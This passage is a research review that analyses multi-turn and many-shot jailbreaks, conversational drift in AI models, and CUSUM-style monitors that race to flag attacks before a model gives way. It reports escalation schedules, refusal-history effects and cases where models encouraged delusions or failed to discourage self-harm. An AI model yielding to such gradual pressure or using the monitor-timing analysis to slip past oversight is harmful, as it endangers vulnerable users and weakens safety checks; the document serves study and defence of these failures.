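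Every filled prompt in the table has about the same length, so length can't explain the differences within a column. On Qwen2.5 7B, real text of any kind was far more effective than meaningless text, and repeating one exchange had no effect, as expected if a repetition adds no evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B, no filler worked at full length. The topic of the harmful examples also mattered. At full length, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 43% to 100% across six topics, though Kim and colleagues describe the topic's influence as limited.

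Content mattered even more in short prompts, where harmful examples led to less compliance than harmless ones, contrary to the simplest theory. With eight examples (about 2,000 tokens), Llama 3.1 70B complied 4% of the time if all were harmful, 29% if half were harmful and 90% if all were harmless. Meaningless examples also led to more compliance than harmful ones on all six models at this length. Safety training may lead a model to treat a prompt containing harmful examples as an attack. The same group's test of Llama 3.1 8B before instruction training supports this explanation, because harmful examples raised the attack's success rate on that model and harmless ones didn't.

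Adding more text didn't always raise the success rate either. With essays, the rate on Llama 3.1 70B reached 91% at about 8,000 tokens but fell to 15% at 128,000.

A serious limitation of all these comparisons is that the prompts opened with an instruction telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The filler may have made the model more likely to follow that instruction instead of weakening refusals by itself. Kim and colleagues also tried a neutral instruction, but the detailed results for it cover only harmful examples. With the neutral instruction, four of the six models complied at most 22% of the time, even at full length. Qwen2.5 7B's compliance rose from 1.6% with 128 examples to 10% with 256 and 92% with 512.

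A steady build-up of the examples' effect would produce much the same pattern as a sudden breakdown near the model's length limit, including that last jump. In log-odds, the three rates are −4.1, −2.2 and +2.4, so each example added about 0.015 nats between 128 and 256 examples, and about 0.018 nats between 256 and 512. At the second pace, the model reaches even odds after roughly 380 examples. The two per-example figures agree only roughly, because the first rate amounts to less than one request in 50.

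### Does length by itself weaken refusals?

The rival explanation is that long inputs impair safety behaviour whatever they contain. Developers may do most of their safety training on short conversations, which very long prompts don't resemble, and the model may attend less to distant instructions. In the evidence theory, this would mean that the prior fades as the input gets longer, instead of evidence accumulating. But if the log-odds start at −6.91 and shrink towards zero, the probability of U never exceeds 50%. Explaining the 95% success rate with meaningless prose therefore requires some positive evidence as well, perhaps from the opening instruction.

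Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested the rival explanation more directly. They gave AI agents harmful and harmless tasks that required tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens. The results differed from model to model:

- GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%.
- Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the main text describes a fall by half.
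- GPT-5's stayed high.
- DeepSeek-V3.1's dipped slightly, then jumped as the prompt approached the model's maximum length.

Padding also lowered the agents' scores on harmless tasks, from 80% to 40% for GPT-4.1-nano and to zero for Grok. Grok refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but by then it could hardly complete a harmful task. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may have been unrelated to safety. Hadeliya and colleagues question whether the refusal rate is a good safety measure in such long prompts.

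Scores also fell faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. A conversation history comes before the latest request, so it resembles the condition in which scores fell more slowly.

These are 2025 models, and the evidence from 2026 is less direct. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both behaved safely every time when the harmful aim was stated outright, but less reliably when they had to infer it from scattered fragments. Their weakness seems to be in recognising the request. Tuning also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

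None of this rules out a length effect at 100,000 tokens or more, but length is a poor explanation for attacks that succeed within five turns, because those conversations are usually far shorter.

### Refusals left in the history

*SoK* aimed to separate the effect of a conversation's organisation from that of its length. It compared three ways of making the same 100 harmful requests: once, repeatedly with small changes of wording after each refusal, and at the end of a conversation that began with harmless questions. Both multi-turn conditions had a limit of ten turns.

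| | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeated after refusal | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradual escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

*SoK* treats the repeated request as a control for length. But that conversation fills up with the model's refusals, which count as evidence for W under the evidence theory. By Theorem 3, each refusal adds to what the attacker must overcome. Refusals also tend to be short, so the repeated conversation probably contains less text. The gap between the last two rows therefore combines the effects of the user's messages and the model's replies.

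Repeating the requests in fresh conversations as well would have helped. With a 12% success rate per attempt on GPT-4o, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once for 72% of requests if all were equally hard, but for only 12% if the same requests succeeded every time and the rest always failed. Without knowing where the true figure lies in that range, we can't tell whether the earlier refusals in the conversation kept the success rate for repeated requests down to 18% or whether most of the requests were just hard.

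*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured how an earlier refusal affected nine commercial models. Every condition ended with the same request for an opinion about which institution of a certain kind deserved a certain criticism, a question the models often declined to answer. Jordan used 60 such questions and asked each one ten times per condition.

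| Model | Asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

A refusal in the history isn't always evidence for further refusal. It raised Claude Opus 5's log-odds of answering by 1.5 nats and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.9, although the two models had complied at similar rates when asked directly. A refusal on an unrelated topic raised compliance only on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 and lowered it significantly on five other models. (The largest reported drop, 30.5 percentage points on Haiku 4.5, exceeds that model's 29.8% rate when asked directly, so the figure contains an error or uses another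 baseline.)

Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy its previous reply stated. After declining to rank every institution as a matter of fact, a model can still offer one opinion without contradicting itself, but a refusal to write something usable also rules out a smaller version of it. The results on other requests fit this explanation. On requests from public benchmarks, which mostly asked for usable material such as instructions or code, an earlier refusal didn't significantly raise any model's compliance, and Opus 5's fell by 13.3 points. Compliance also fell in the earlier cybersecurity experiment, where the history contained two refusals of the same request.

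So how much evidence a refusal provides depends on the model and on exactly what it refused. The earlier calculations gave every refusal a fixed value of −0.6 nats, which is at best an average over very different cases.

The substance of the final request mattered more than the content, length or order of the earlier text. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic. With no conversation beforehand, the models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries.

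### The order of the turns

*SoK* also varied the order of the questions leading up to 50 harmful requests, keeping the number of turns fixed. Each preliminary question had a harmfulness label. One schedule went from the mildest to the most harmful, another used only mild questions, and a third mixed the levels at random.

| Model | Increasing | Mild only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
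| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Order made a clear difference on three of the seven models. The 34-point gap on Llama 3 is nearly four standard errors, but the gaps between increasing and random order on ChatGLM, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 could be chance. Random order reduced the attack's success most on the two Vicuna models, which are easy to attack, although *SoK* describes the increasing schedule's advantage as greatest on well-defended models such as ChatGLM and Llama 3. In a related test, the attack succeeded on Vicuna 7B 98% of the time in the first and mildest round, which may be why its first two columns are identical.

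Pacing also mattered. Seven schedules with the same end point and the same number of steps had average final success rates between 71% and 90%. On Llama 3, two schedules that differed only in the order of two steps succeeded 96% and 20% of the time. Under one schedule, the success rate on Qwen2 reached 90% in the second round but fell to 10% by the fourth, which shouldn't have happened if each round only added evidence for U.

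These results contradict the simplest version of the theory, in which contributions add up regardless of order, but they are consistent with Bayes' rule for two reasons.

The probability of a message depends on the messages before it. A pointed question is unsurprising after several related ones but can look like an attack without them, so the same sentence can provide different evidence at different points in a conversation.

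The second is that the order of the user's messages changes the model's replies, which are evidence too. Suppose the log-odds start at −5 and four user messages add 5 nats in total, whatever their order. In one order, the model answers the first three messages, and each answer adds 0.5 nats. The log-odds before the last reply are +1.5, a probability of 82%. In another order, the model answers one of the first three messages and refuses the other two, and each refusal subtracts 0.6 nats. The log-odds before the last reply are now −0.7, a probability of 33%. To measure the effect of order alone, an experimenter would have to write the replies in advance and move each one together with its question.

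Kim and colleagues shuffled the examples in their prompts over five runs. The success rates usually changed by only a few points, which suggests the order of interchangeable examples matters little. However, many of the reported standard deviations are exactly zero, even where the success rate was well above zero, so some prompts may not have changed between runs.

### Three candidates for the hidden hypothesis

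So far U has stood for any hypothesis under which the unwanted behaviour belongs in the text. At least three hypotheses fit that description, and they make different predictions.

| | The assistant is an ill-behaved character | The request is harmless | The assistant answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier harmful answers | Raise compliance | Lower it, by making the request look harmful | Raise it |
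| Earlier harmless answers | Lower it slightly or do nothing | Raise it if they make the request look innocent | Raise it |
| Who wrote the earlier answers | Matters | Matters little | Matters |
| The model's internal state when it complies | Registers harm | Does not register harm | Registers harm |
| An unrelated, openly harmful request afterwards | Likely to succeed | Likely to fail | Likely to succeed |

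For gradually built conversations, the most direct evidence concerns the model's internal state. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues studied five successful jailbreak conversations with Llama 3 8B and with a version of it hardened by "circuit breakers", fine-tuning that disrupts the internal states associated with harmful output (*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, 2025). They trained a classifier on single-turn examples to distinguish internal states during harmful replies from those during harmless ones. Then they kept the final harmful reply of each conversation fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model could see.

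The classifier counted fewer words of the reply as harmful as the model saw more turns, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn. Replacing the history with a direct statement of the aim sharply raised the share classed as harmful, although the reply was word for word the same. The harmless-request hypothesis predicts this, and it would also explain why the hardening works much better against single prompts than against multi-turn attacks. The hardening cut the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but it cut that of automated multi-turn attacks only from 64.2% to 54.2%.

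Two further tests examined the role of the model's own replies. Hiding the earlier answers made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations and hardly mattered in others. Putting the whole history into one user message, so that nothing marked the earlier answers as the model's own, left the classifier's results almost unchanged. If the model were inferring its own character from those answers, removing the sign that they were its own should have made more difference. By contrast, in the experiment that gave Gemini 3.1 Pro examples of bad advice, the rate of misaligned replies changed more than tenfold depending on how the answers were presented in the prompt.

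However, the classifier may not measure harmfulness, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. It was trained on single-turn examples, so any long history might shift the language model's internal state away from what the classifier labels harmful. They don't report a comparison with the same number of irrelevant turns, which would have tested this. The classifier's accuracy of over 99% may also be inflated, because they seem to have divided the data by word rather than by reply, which would put parts of the same reply in both the training and test sets. All five conversations had succeeded, so the study can't show whether failed ones look different.

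Kim and colleagues favour something closer to the third hypothesis, a "general tendency to generate responses". Harmless examples show an assistant that always answers, but essays and meaningless prose also worked, even though they contain no answers. On Llama 3.1 70B, the hypothesis that the request is harmless better explains the results for short prompts, since compliance rose steadily as the share of harmful examples fell.

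Jordan's experiment is evidence against the third hypothesis for current models. Answering one harmless question lowered compliance with the next request in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points, whereas the hypothesis predicts a slight increase. The experiment is weaker evidence about the second hypothesis, because the models had mostly declined those requests because they lacked grounds for a verdict, not because of harm. It also doesn't show the effect of irrelevant text, since the harmless question was always on the same topic as the request.

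The best evidence for the first hypothesis comes from many-shot prompts, where eight examples of bad financial advice led Gemini 3.1 Pro to give bad answers on unrelated subjects. Misjudging a single request would not explain those answers. Persona drift in ordinary conversation, if it occurs, would be a milder form of the same effect.

A model could also recognise harm and answer anyway. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports such a result for models retrained on harmless data. Retraining changes a model's parameters, unlike a conversation, so this result doesn't show that a conversation can separate recognition from refusal in the same way. It does mean that a model's compliance alone can't show which explanation is correct.

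The last row of the table suggests the cleanest test. After a gradually built conversation has succeeded, the experimenter would make an unrelated, openly harmful request in that conversation and the same request in a new one, then compare the results. A refusal in the original conversation would support the second hypothesis, while compliance would support the first or third. The answer matters for counting turns because each hypothesis has its own prior and its own rate of evidence. If many-shot prompts work by changing the character and gradual conversations work by disguising the request, researchers can't use a prior measured with one method to predict the crossing point of the other.

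## Does ordinary conversation drift without an attacker?

A model's safeguards can weaken in a long conversation even if nobody is trying to break them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long interactions and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violated its safeguards. OpenAI did not specify how many turns this might take.

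Researchers have since measured drift in simulated and real conversations, and found that how far a model drifts depends strongly on the subject and the user. In most of the data, drift looks more like a shift to a new level than a steady build-up, although very long conversation histories seem to add a slow further change.

### Distance from the usual character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

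1. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as its default self and as 275 other characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost.
2. For each character, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) over the words of its replies.
3. They subtracted the average for the other characters from the average for the default self. The result is a direction in the space of activations, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character.

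They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another model simulating the user. When GPT-5 played the user, Qwen 3 32B stayed within the Assistant's usual range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same for all three models and with two other simulated users.

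A model can leave its default character without becoming harmful. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns in which a model played some role, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The model answered harmfully more often when its opening reply was further from the Assistant end of the axis, but the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The model was also explicitly instructed to play these roles. The evidence that drift in an unscripted conversation leads to harm consists of a few case studies, including one in which Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

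The proposed remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis and moves the activations back up to it whenever they fall below. On Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Before capping, the attacks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so more than a quarter would still work. The measured reduction may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same kinds of test. In the case studies of delusion and emotional dependence, capping prevented the harmful replies when the researchers replayed the same user messages.

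### Steady drift and equilibrium

Two simple models of the log-odds L of the unwanted hypothesis, U, make different predictions about long conversations. In the first, L takes a random walk with steady drift:

L(t+1) = L(t) + μ + noise.

If μ, the average change per turn in the log-odds L of unwanted behaviour, is positive, L always reaches zero eventually, and the average number of turns this takes is roughly its starting distance below zero divided by μ. At 0.1 nats per turn, L takes about 40 turns on average to rise from −4 (a probability of 1.8%) to zero (50%).

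In the second model, something pulls L back towards an equilibrium L*:

L(t+1) = L* + φ × (L(t) − L*) + noise.

φ is the share of any deviation that survives to the next turn. If φ is 1, nothing pulls L back, and if it is 0, the model's state depends only on the latest turn. In the earlier example, where the model keeps its prior but loses 10% of past evidence each turn, φ is 0.9.

Suppose the equilibrium L* is −4, φ is 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.9 nats per turn. In the long run, L varies around −4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. It is above the threshold of zero after 0.4% of turns, and the first crossing typically takes several hundred turns. If the equilibrium is lowered to −6, L is above zero about 120 times less often, so extra distance from the threshold protects the model far more than it does under steady drift.

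A user who adds the same evidence c at every turn raises the equilibrium by c/(1 − φ), which is 5c in this example. The table shows results for a conversation that starts at −4, and its turn counts ignore noise.

| Evidence added per turn | Turns to even odds with no pull | New equilibrium with the pull | Turns to even odds with the pull | Long-run share of turns above even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
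| 0 | never | −4 | never | 0.4% |
| 0.4 nats | 10 | −2 | never | 9% |
| 0.8 nats | 5 | 0 | approached but not reached | 50% |
| 1.2 nats | 4 | +2 | 5 | 91% |
| 1.6 nats | 3 | +4 | 4 | 99.6% |

If a user adds 0.4 nats at every turn, the pull usually keeps the model below the threshold no matter how long the conversation lasts, while a user who adds 1.2 nats per turn gets the model past it in five turns. An attack that succeeds quickly therefore doesn't show that ordinary conversation would produce the same result more slowly.

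These equations describe log-odds, which none of the drift studies measured directly. Bigelow and colleagues found that pushing activations in a fixed direction acts like adding a constant to the log-odds, so it is plausible that position on the Assistant Axis behaves similarly. But that axis concerns the model's character, which is only one candidate for the hidden hypothesis.

### Evidence for an equilibrium

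To test what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues predicted its position from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message moved the model a certain distance from wherever it already was, the message should have predicted the movement much better.

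A model that responds mainly to the latest message would produce this pattern. The change between two replies also depends on the previous message, so the latest one can explain only part of it. For example, suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in the model's position, the relevant content of successive messages has a correlation of 0.55, and the remaining variation is independent from turn to turn. The latest message then explains about 10% of the variation in movement between replies. The steady-looking drift in therapy conversations could therefore come from users' messages becoming more emotional.

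The result doesn't rule out a lasting effect of earlier turns, though, because users write their messages in response to the conversation, and the latest message therefore also carries information about those turns. If the analysis pooled all four domains, as the number of messages suggests, some of its accuracy also came from distinguishing therapy messages from coding messages.

In one case study, Qwen 3 32B moved far from the Assistant persona after an instruction to play a broker of inside information, and it answered unethical questions. A series of ordinary practical questions then brought it back into its usual range. After those questions, the model refused another harmful request in half of the repeated runs, whereas it had consistently complied before them.

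Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Drift No More?* that drift is bounded. They measured the KL divergence between a model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 models rewrote a passage under fixed rules over eight turns while the user made increasingly incompatible requests. In another, the models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing.

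Their statistical evidence for a restoring force is weaker than it looks. They fitted the change in divergence at each turn as a + b × D, where D is the current divergence, and took a negative b as a sign of a restoring force. Without reminders, b was between −0.96 and −1.43. Independent random numbers around a fixed average would give a b of −1, because the current value then has no effect on the next. The reported rank correlations match what seven data points can produce, so each fit probably used only the seven changes in one averaged curve. With so few points, even a random walk with no restoring force tends to give a clearly negative b.

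Reminding the models of the goal lowered the average divergence in the customer conversations by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues report that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium, but their estimate of it for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. For the 8B model with reminders, b was −2.44. Taken literally, every deviation would change sign and grow by 44% at the next turn, so the divergence would not settle. The narrow range of the measured divergence is better evidence that it settles than these fits are, but it comes from short conversations about harmless tasks.

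In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with no human taking part. Some pairs were copies of one model and others were different models. Debates between copies separated into regions characteristic of each model, and repeated runs reached similar regions. When two copies discussed a topic without assigned sides, their reported opinions settled at levels that varied by model instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

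Ko and Geiping's main measure of separation adds little to this. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies. They treat a score above one as evidence of separate regions, but the score is always above one because the squared distance includes both models' spreads. Two identical groups of replies would score about two, and the eight scores they report range from 1.5 to 4.1.

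In debates between different models, a partner can shift a model's end point. Across 17 pairs, the final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to its own copy. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved from its own end point towards its partner's. The average was 27% of the way for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 67% for GPT-4.1 nano. Random variation inflates these percentages, because the model's movement and the direction towards its partner are both measured from the same noisy starting point. More convincing evidence is that models that talked to Claude Haiku began commenting more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does when it talks to its own copy.

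### Drift in long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues' models stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations, but those conversations lasted at most 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, each 28 to 2,484 user turns long. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy a personal question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant manner. As a control, the tested model also answered after meaningless filler of the same length.

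After one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after filler. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower, GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. The behaviour measured, naming a favourite language, is harmless, and the size of the effect depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores for Claude Sonnet 5 fell by an average of 0.165 points, but other judges' scores differed even in the direction of the change.

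The drop was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards. In a finer measurement near the start of a session, some models shifted almost immediately and others after tens of agent steps. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the original sessions. These results fit a quick move to a new stable level set by the kind of text in the context, since steady drift should have produced much larger drops at the later checkpoints.

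Shortening the history didn't return the models to their original behaviour. Coding agents regularly replace old parts of a session with a summary, and across 169 of these replacements the score gap changed by only −0.03 on average. If the drift depended on the total amount of text, removing much of that text should have reduced the drift.

### Evidence that the history still matters

The strongest evidence that the shift isn't confined to the early turns comes from the conversations of people who suffered psychological harm. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed excerpts from 18 such users' real conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, and had newer models write the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when given 350 more messages from earlier in the same conversation.

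In log-odds, the rise is 0.49 nats, or less than 0.003 nats per turn if a turn is two messages. At that rate, overcoming a deficit of 6.91 nats would take about 2,500 turns. The multi-turn attacks described earlier succeeded within a few turns, so the two processes probably have little in common beyond a growing conversation history. The comparison covers only two conversation lengths, so it can't distinguish steady drift from a slow approach to an equilibrium.

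For GPT-5.4, every additional 100 messages raised the rate of replies that encouraged delusions by about four percentage points and the rate of replies that suggested a personal relationship by about six. These estimates account for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Differences between models were much larger. With the standard excerpts, GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 50.3% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. Moore and colleagues chose harmful excerpts, so these rates don't apply to ordinary users.

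Most conversations are not that long, even among people who were harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which analyses the collection these excerpts come from, reports 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. The mean is 82 messages per conversation, but the median is 14.

Drift can also rise and then fall in ordinary use. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions designed for the care of older adults and found that the assistant strayed from its intended function, limits or procedure in about 10% of its turns. In physical wellness sessions, the rate rose from 3% at the start to a peak of 38% around two-thirds of the way through, while in social wellness sessions it never exceeded 11%. Steady accumulation would have put the peak at the end, so the earlier peak suggests that the subject at each stage affected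 the rate.

### Users who keep pressing

A user can pressure a model without meaning to attack it. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 patients who sought reassurance from DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. A conversation ended when the model overstepped a limit, most often by promising that everything would be fine. Each model talked with the same 50 patients in two modes. The patients followed a fixed plan of escalation in one mode and adjusted their pressure to the model's previous reply in the other.

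The model overstepped in about 88% of conversations in both modes, but the first breach came at turn 9.21 on average with the fixed plan and at turn 4.64 with adaptive pressure. Under the equilibrium model, the breach comes earlier because adaptive patients raise the equilibrium sooner, but steady drift at twice the speed would explain the averages equally well. The fixed plans also began with everyday subjects, for six turns in the published example, so the nine-turn average partly reflects when the pressure started.

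*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested deliberate pressure for much longer, with a simulated user pursuing one harmful aim over 51 replies from the model. When the user requested specialised medical advice, GPT-OSS-20B's share of safe replies fell from 90% at the first reply to 46% at the sixth and 28% at the last. The log-odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 0.47 nats per turn over the first five turns, but by less than 0.02 nats per turn over the remaining 45. If the early rate had continued, almost no replies would have been safe by the end.

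Gemma 4 26B slowed down in much the same way. This looks like a move towards a higher equilibrium under constant pressure, with a slow further rise. But the figures are averages, so they would also level off if some conversations got stuck in refusal and others in compliance.

The conversation history probably mattered, because the model's replies became less safe even as the user's messages became milder. A model that responded only to the latest message should have given safer replies instead. Salmani and Lewis are cautious about this conclusion because their automatic classifier may have missed harmful aims behind mild wording. They also used only two requests.

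### Later tests by OpenAI

Two months after acknowledging the problem, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported results from a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable, and found that an October version of GPT-5 stayed safer as conversations about self-harm grew longer. It didn't state how many turns the conversations had.

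OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to answer an ambiguous request more cautiously if the user showed signs of distress or harmful intent earlier in the conversation. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't say whether these are relative improvements or percentage points.

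ChatGPT can also carry short safety notes from one conversation into another, for a limited time and only when they are relevant to a serious risk. With these notes, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A new chat with such a note doesn't start from the model's usual prior, so starting a new chat no longer always erases all earlier evidence.

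## Can a monitor recognise an attack before the model gives way?

Every turn that moves a model towards unwanted behaviour also gives a monitor some evidence about whether the user is attacking, provided that attackers' messages differ at all from ordinary ones. The monitor succeeds if this evidence reaches its alarm threshold before the model's log-odds reach the crossing point.

### A running sum that resets at zero

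Wald's sequential test assumes that the same hypothesis holds from the first observation to the last, but an attack can begin after a long harmless exchange. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, handles this case. After turn t, it updates a total G as

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + ℓ_t),

where ℓ_t is the turn's log-likelihood ratio for an attack over ordinary use. It raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold h.

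In ordinary conversation ℓ is negative on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once an attack begins, the total rises on average by D per turn, where D is the KL divergence of attack turns from ordinary ones. The reset stops harmless turns from pushing the total below zero, which would delay detection. Suppose the remark from the earlier example appears in half of attack turns and a tenth of ordinary ones, and h is 6.9. An attack that starts after 20 ordinary turns then takes about 14 turns to detect. Without the reset, the total would have fallen to about −7.4 before the attack began, and detection would take about 28 turns.

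A test that never stops watching will eventually raise a false alarm, so the theory limits how often this happens. Let γ be the average number of turns before a false alarm when there is no attack. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay when γ is large, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. That delay is about

ln γ / D.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that the test must collect ln γ nats before it stops and that each observation after the change adds D nats. A threshold of h = ln γ is enough to keep false alarms within the limit set by γ, according to *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024).

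With the threshold h at 6.9, false alarms are at least 1,000 turns apart on average. The share of conversations with a false alarm also depends on their length. In a ten-turn conversation, a false run of evidence could start at any of the ten turns, and each run has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the threshold, so at most about 1% of such conversations trigger a false alarm.

The guarantee assumes that turns are independent and that the distributions of both attack turns and ordinary turns are known. If only a range of possible distributions is known, the monitor can use the CUSUM test for the least favourable pair of distributions in that range, but *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) finds that this generally takes longer to detect an attack than a test built for the true pair.

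### The race between model and monitor

As before, a model with a deficit of 13.8 nats that gains 1 nat a turn crosses after about 14 turns. The number of turns the monitor needs to raise the alarm is its threshold divided by the evidence it gains per turn. The table shows when the alarm is raised if the attack starts at the first turn.

| Average turns between false alarms | Threshold | Alarm at 0.3 nats per turn | At 0.6 nats | At 1.2 nats |
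|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 15.4 turns | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 30.7 | 15.4 | 7.7 |

With a threshold of 6.9 nats, a monitor that gains 0.3 nats a turn raises the alarm about nine turns after the model gives way, while one that gains 0.6 raises it at turn 12, two turns before. To raise the alarm just as the model gives way, a monitor must gain 0.5 nats a turn, which is half the model's rate because the monitor's threshold is half the model's deficit. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats to the threshold. At 0.6 nats a turn, this delays the alarm by about four turns, so it comes after the model has given way.

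A monitor that is faster than the model on average can still be slower in some conversations. If the evidence per turn is normally distributed with a variance of twice its mean, and varies independently for the monitor and the model, the monitor that gains 0.6 nats per turn recognises the attack before the model gives way only about two-thirds of the time.

Short attacks give a monitor little time to accumulate evidence. In the studies described earlier, attacks took between 1.2 and 4.5 turns on average. To raise an alarm within 1.2 turns, a monitor with a threshold of 6.9 nats would need 5.8 nats of evidence per turn, which in effect means judging single messages. Within 4.5 turns, it would need 1.5 nats per turn.

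Text that moves a model toward unwanted behaviour need not give a monitor more evidence of an attack, because the model's evidence and the monitor's concern different hypotheses. If a conversation succeeds by making a request look harmless, the same text may also make an attack seem less likely to a monitor that reads it in the same way. A monitor that checks each reply before the user sees it has an easier task. Even after the model gives way, the monitor can still block the unwanted reply, which is itself strong evidence of an attack.

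### Adding up risk scores

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built a monitor around CUSUM. It works in four steps.

1. Before each reply, it reads the internal state of the model, Qwen2.5 7B, and extracts features related to refusal.
2. A small network turns these features into a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. The monitor converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a CUSUM total.
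4. If the total is close to the threshold but below it, a second network simulates eight hostile and eight harmless continuations, each three turns long. A large gap between their totals triggers an early alarm.

On three benchmarks, SafeDream raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, and flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. An alarm on the turn when the model complied would also have been in time, because the monitor checks the conversation before the model replies. The five separate safety classifiers in the comparison were late on average.

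Removing CUSUM from the system raised the share of attacks caught on the main benchmark from 88.7% to 93.8% and the lead from 1.11 turns to 1.49, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. Adding up evidence with CUSUM therefore made the monitor slower but less prone to false alarms, as the theory predicts. Without the simulated continuations, the lead fell to 0.53 turns.

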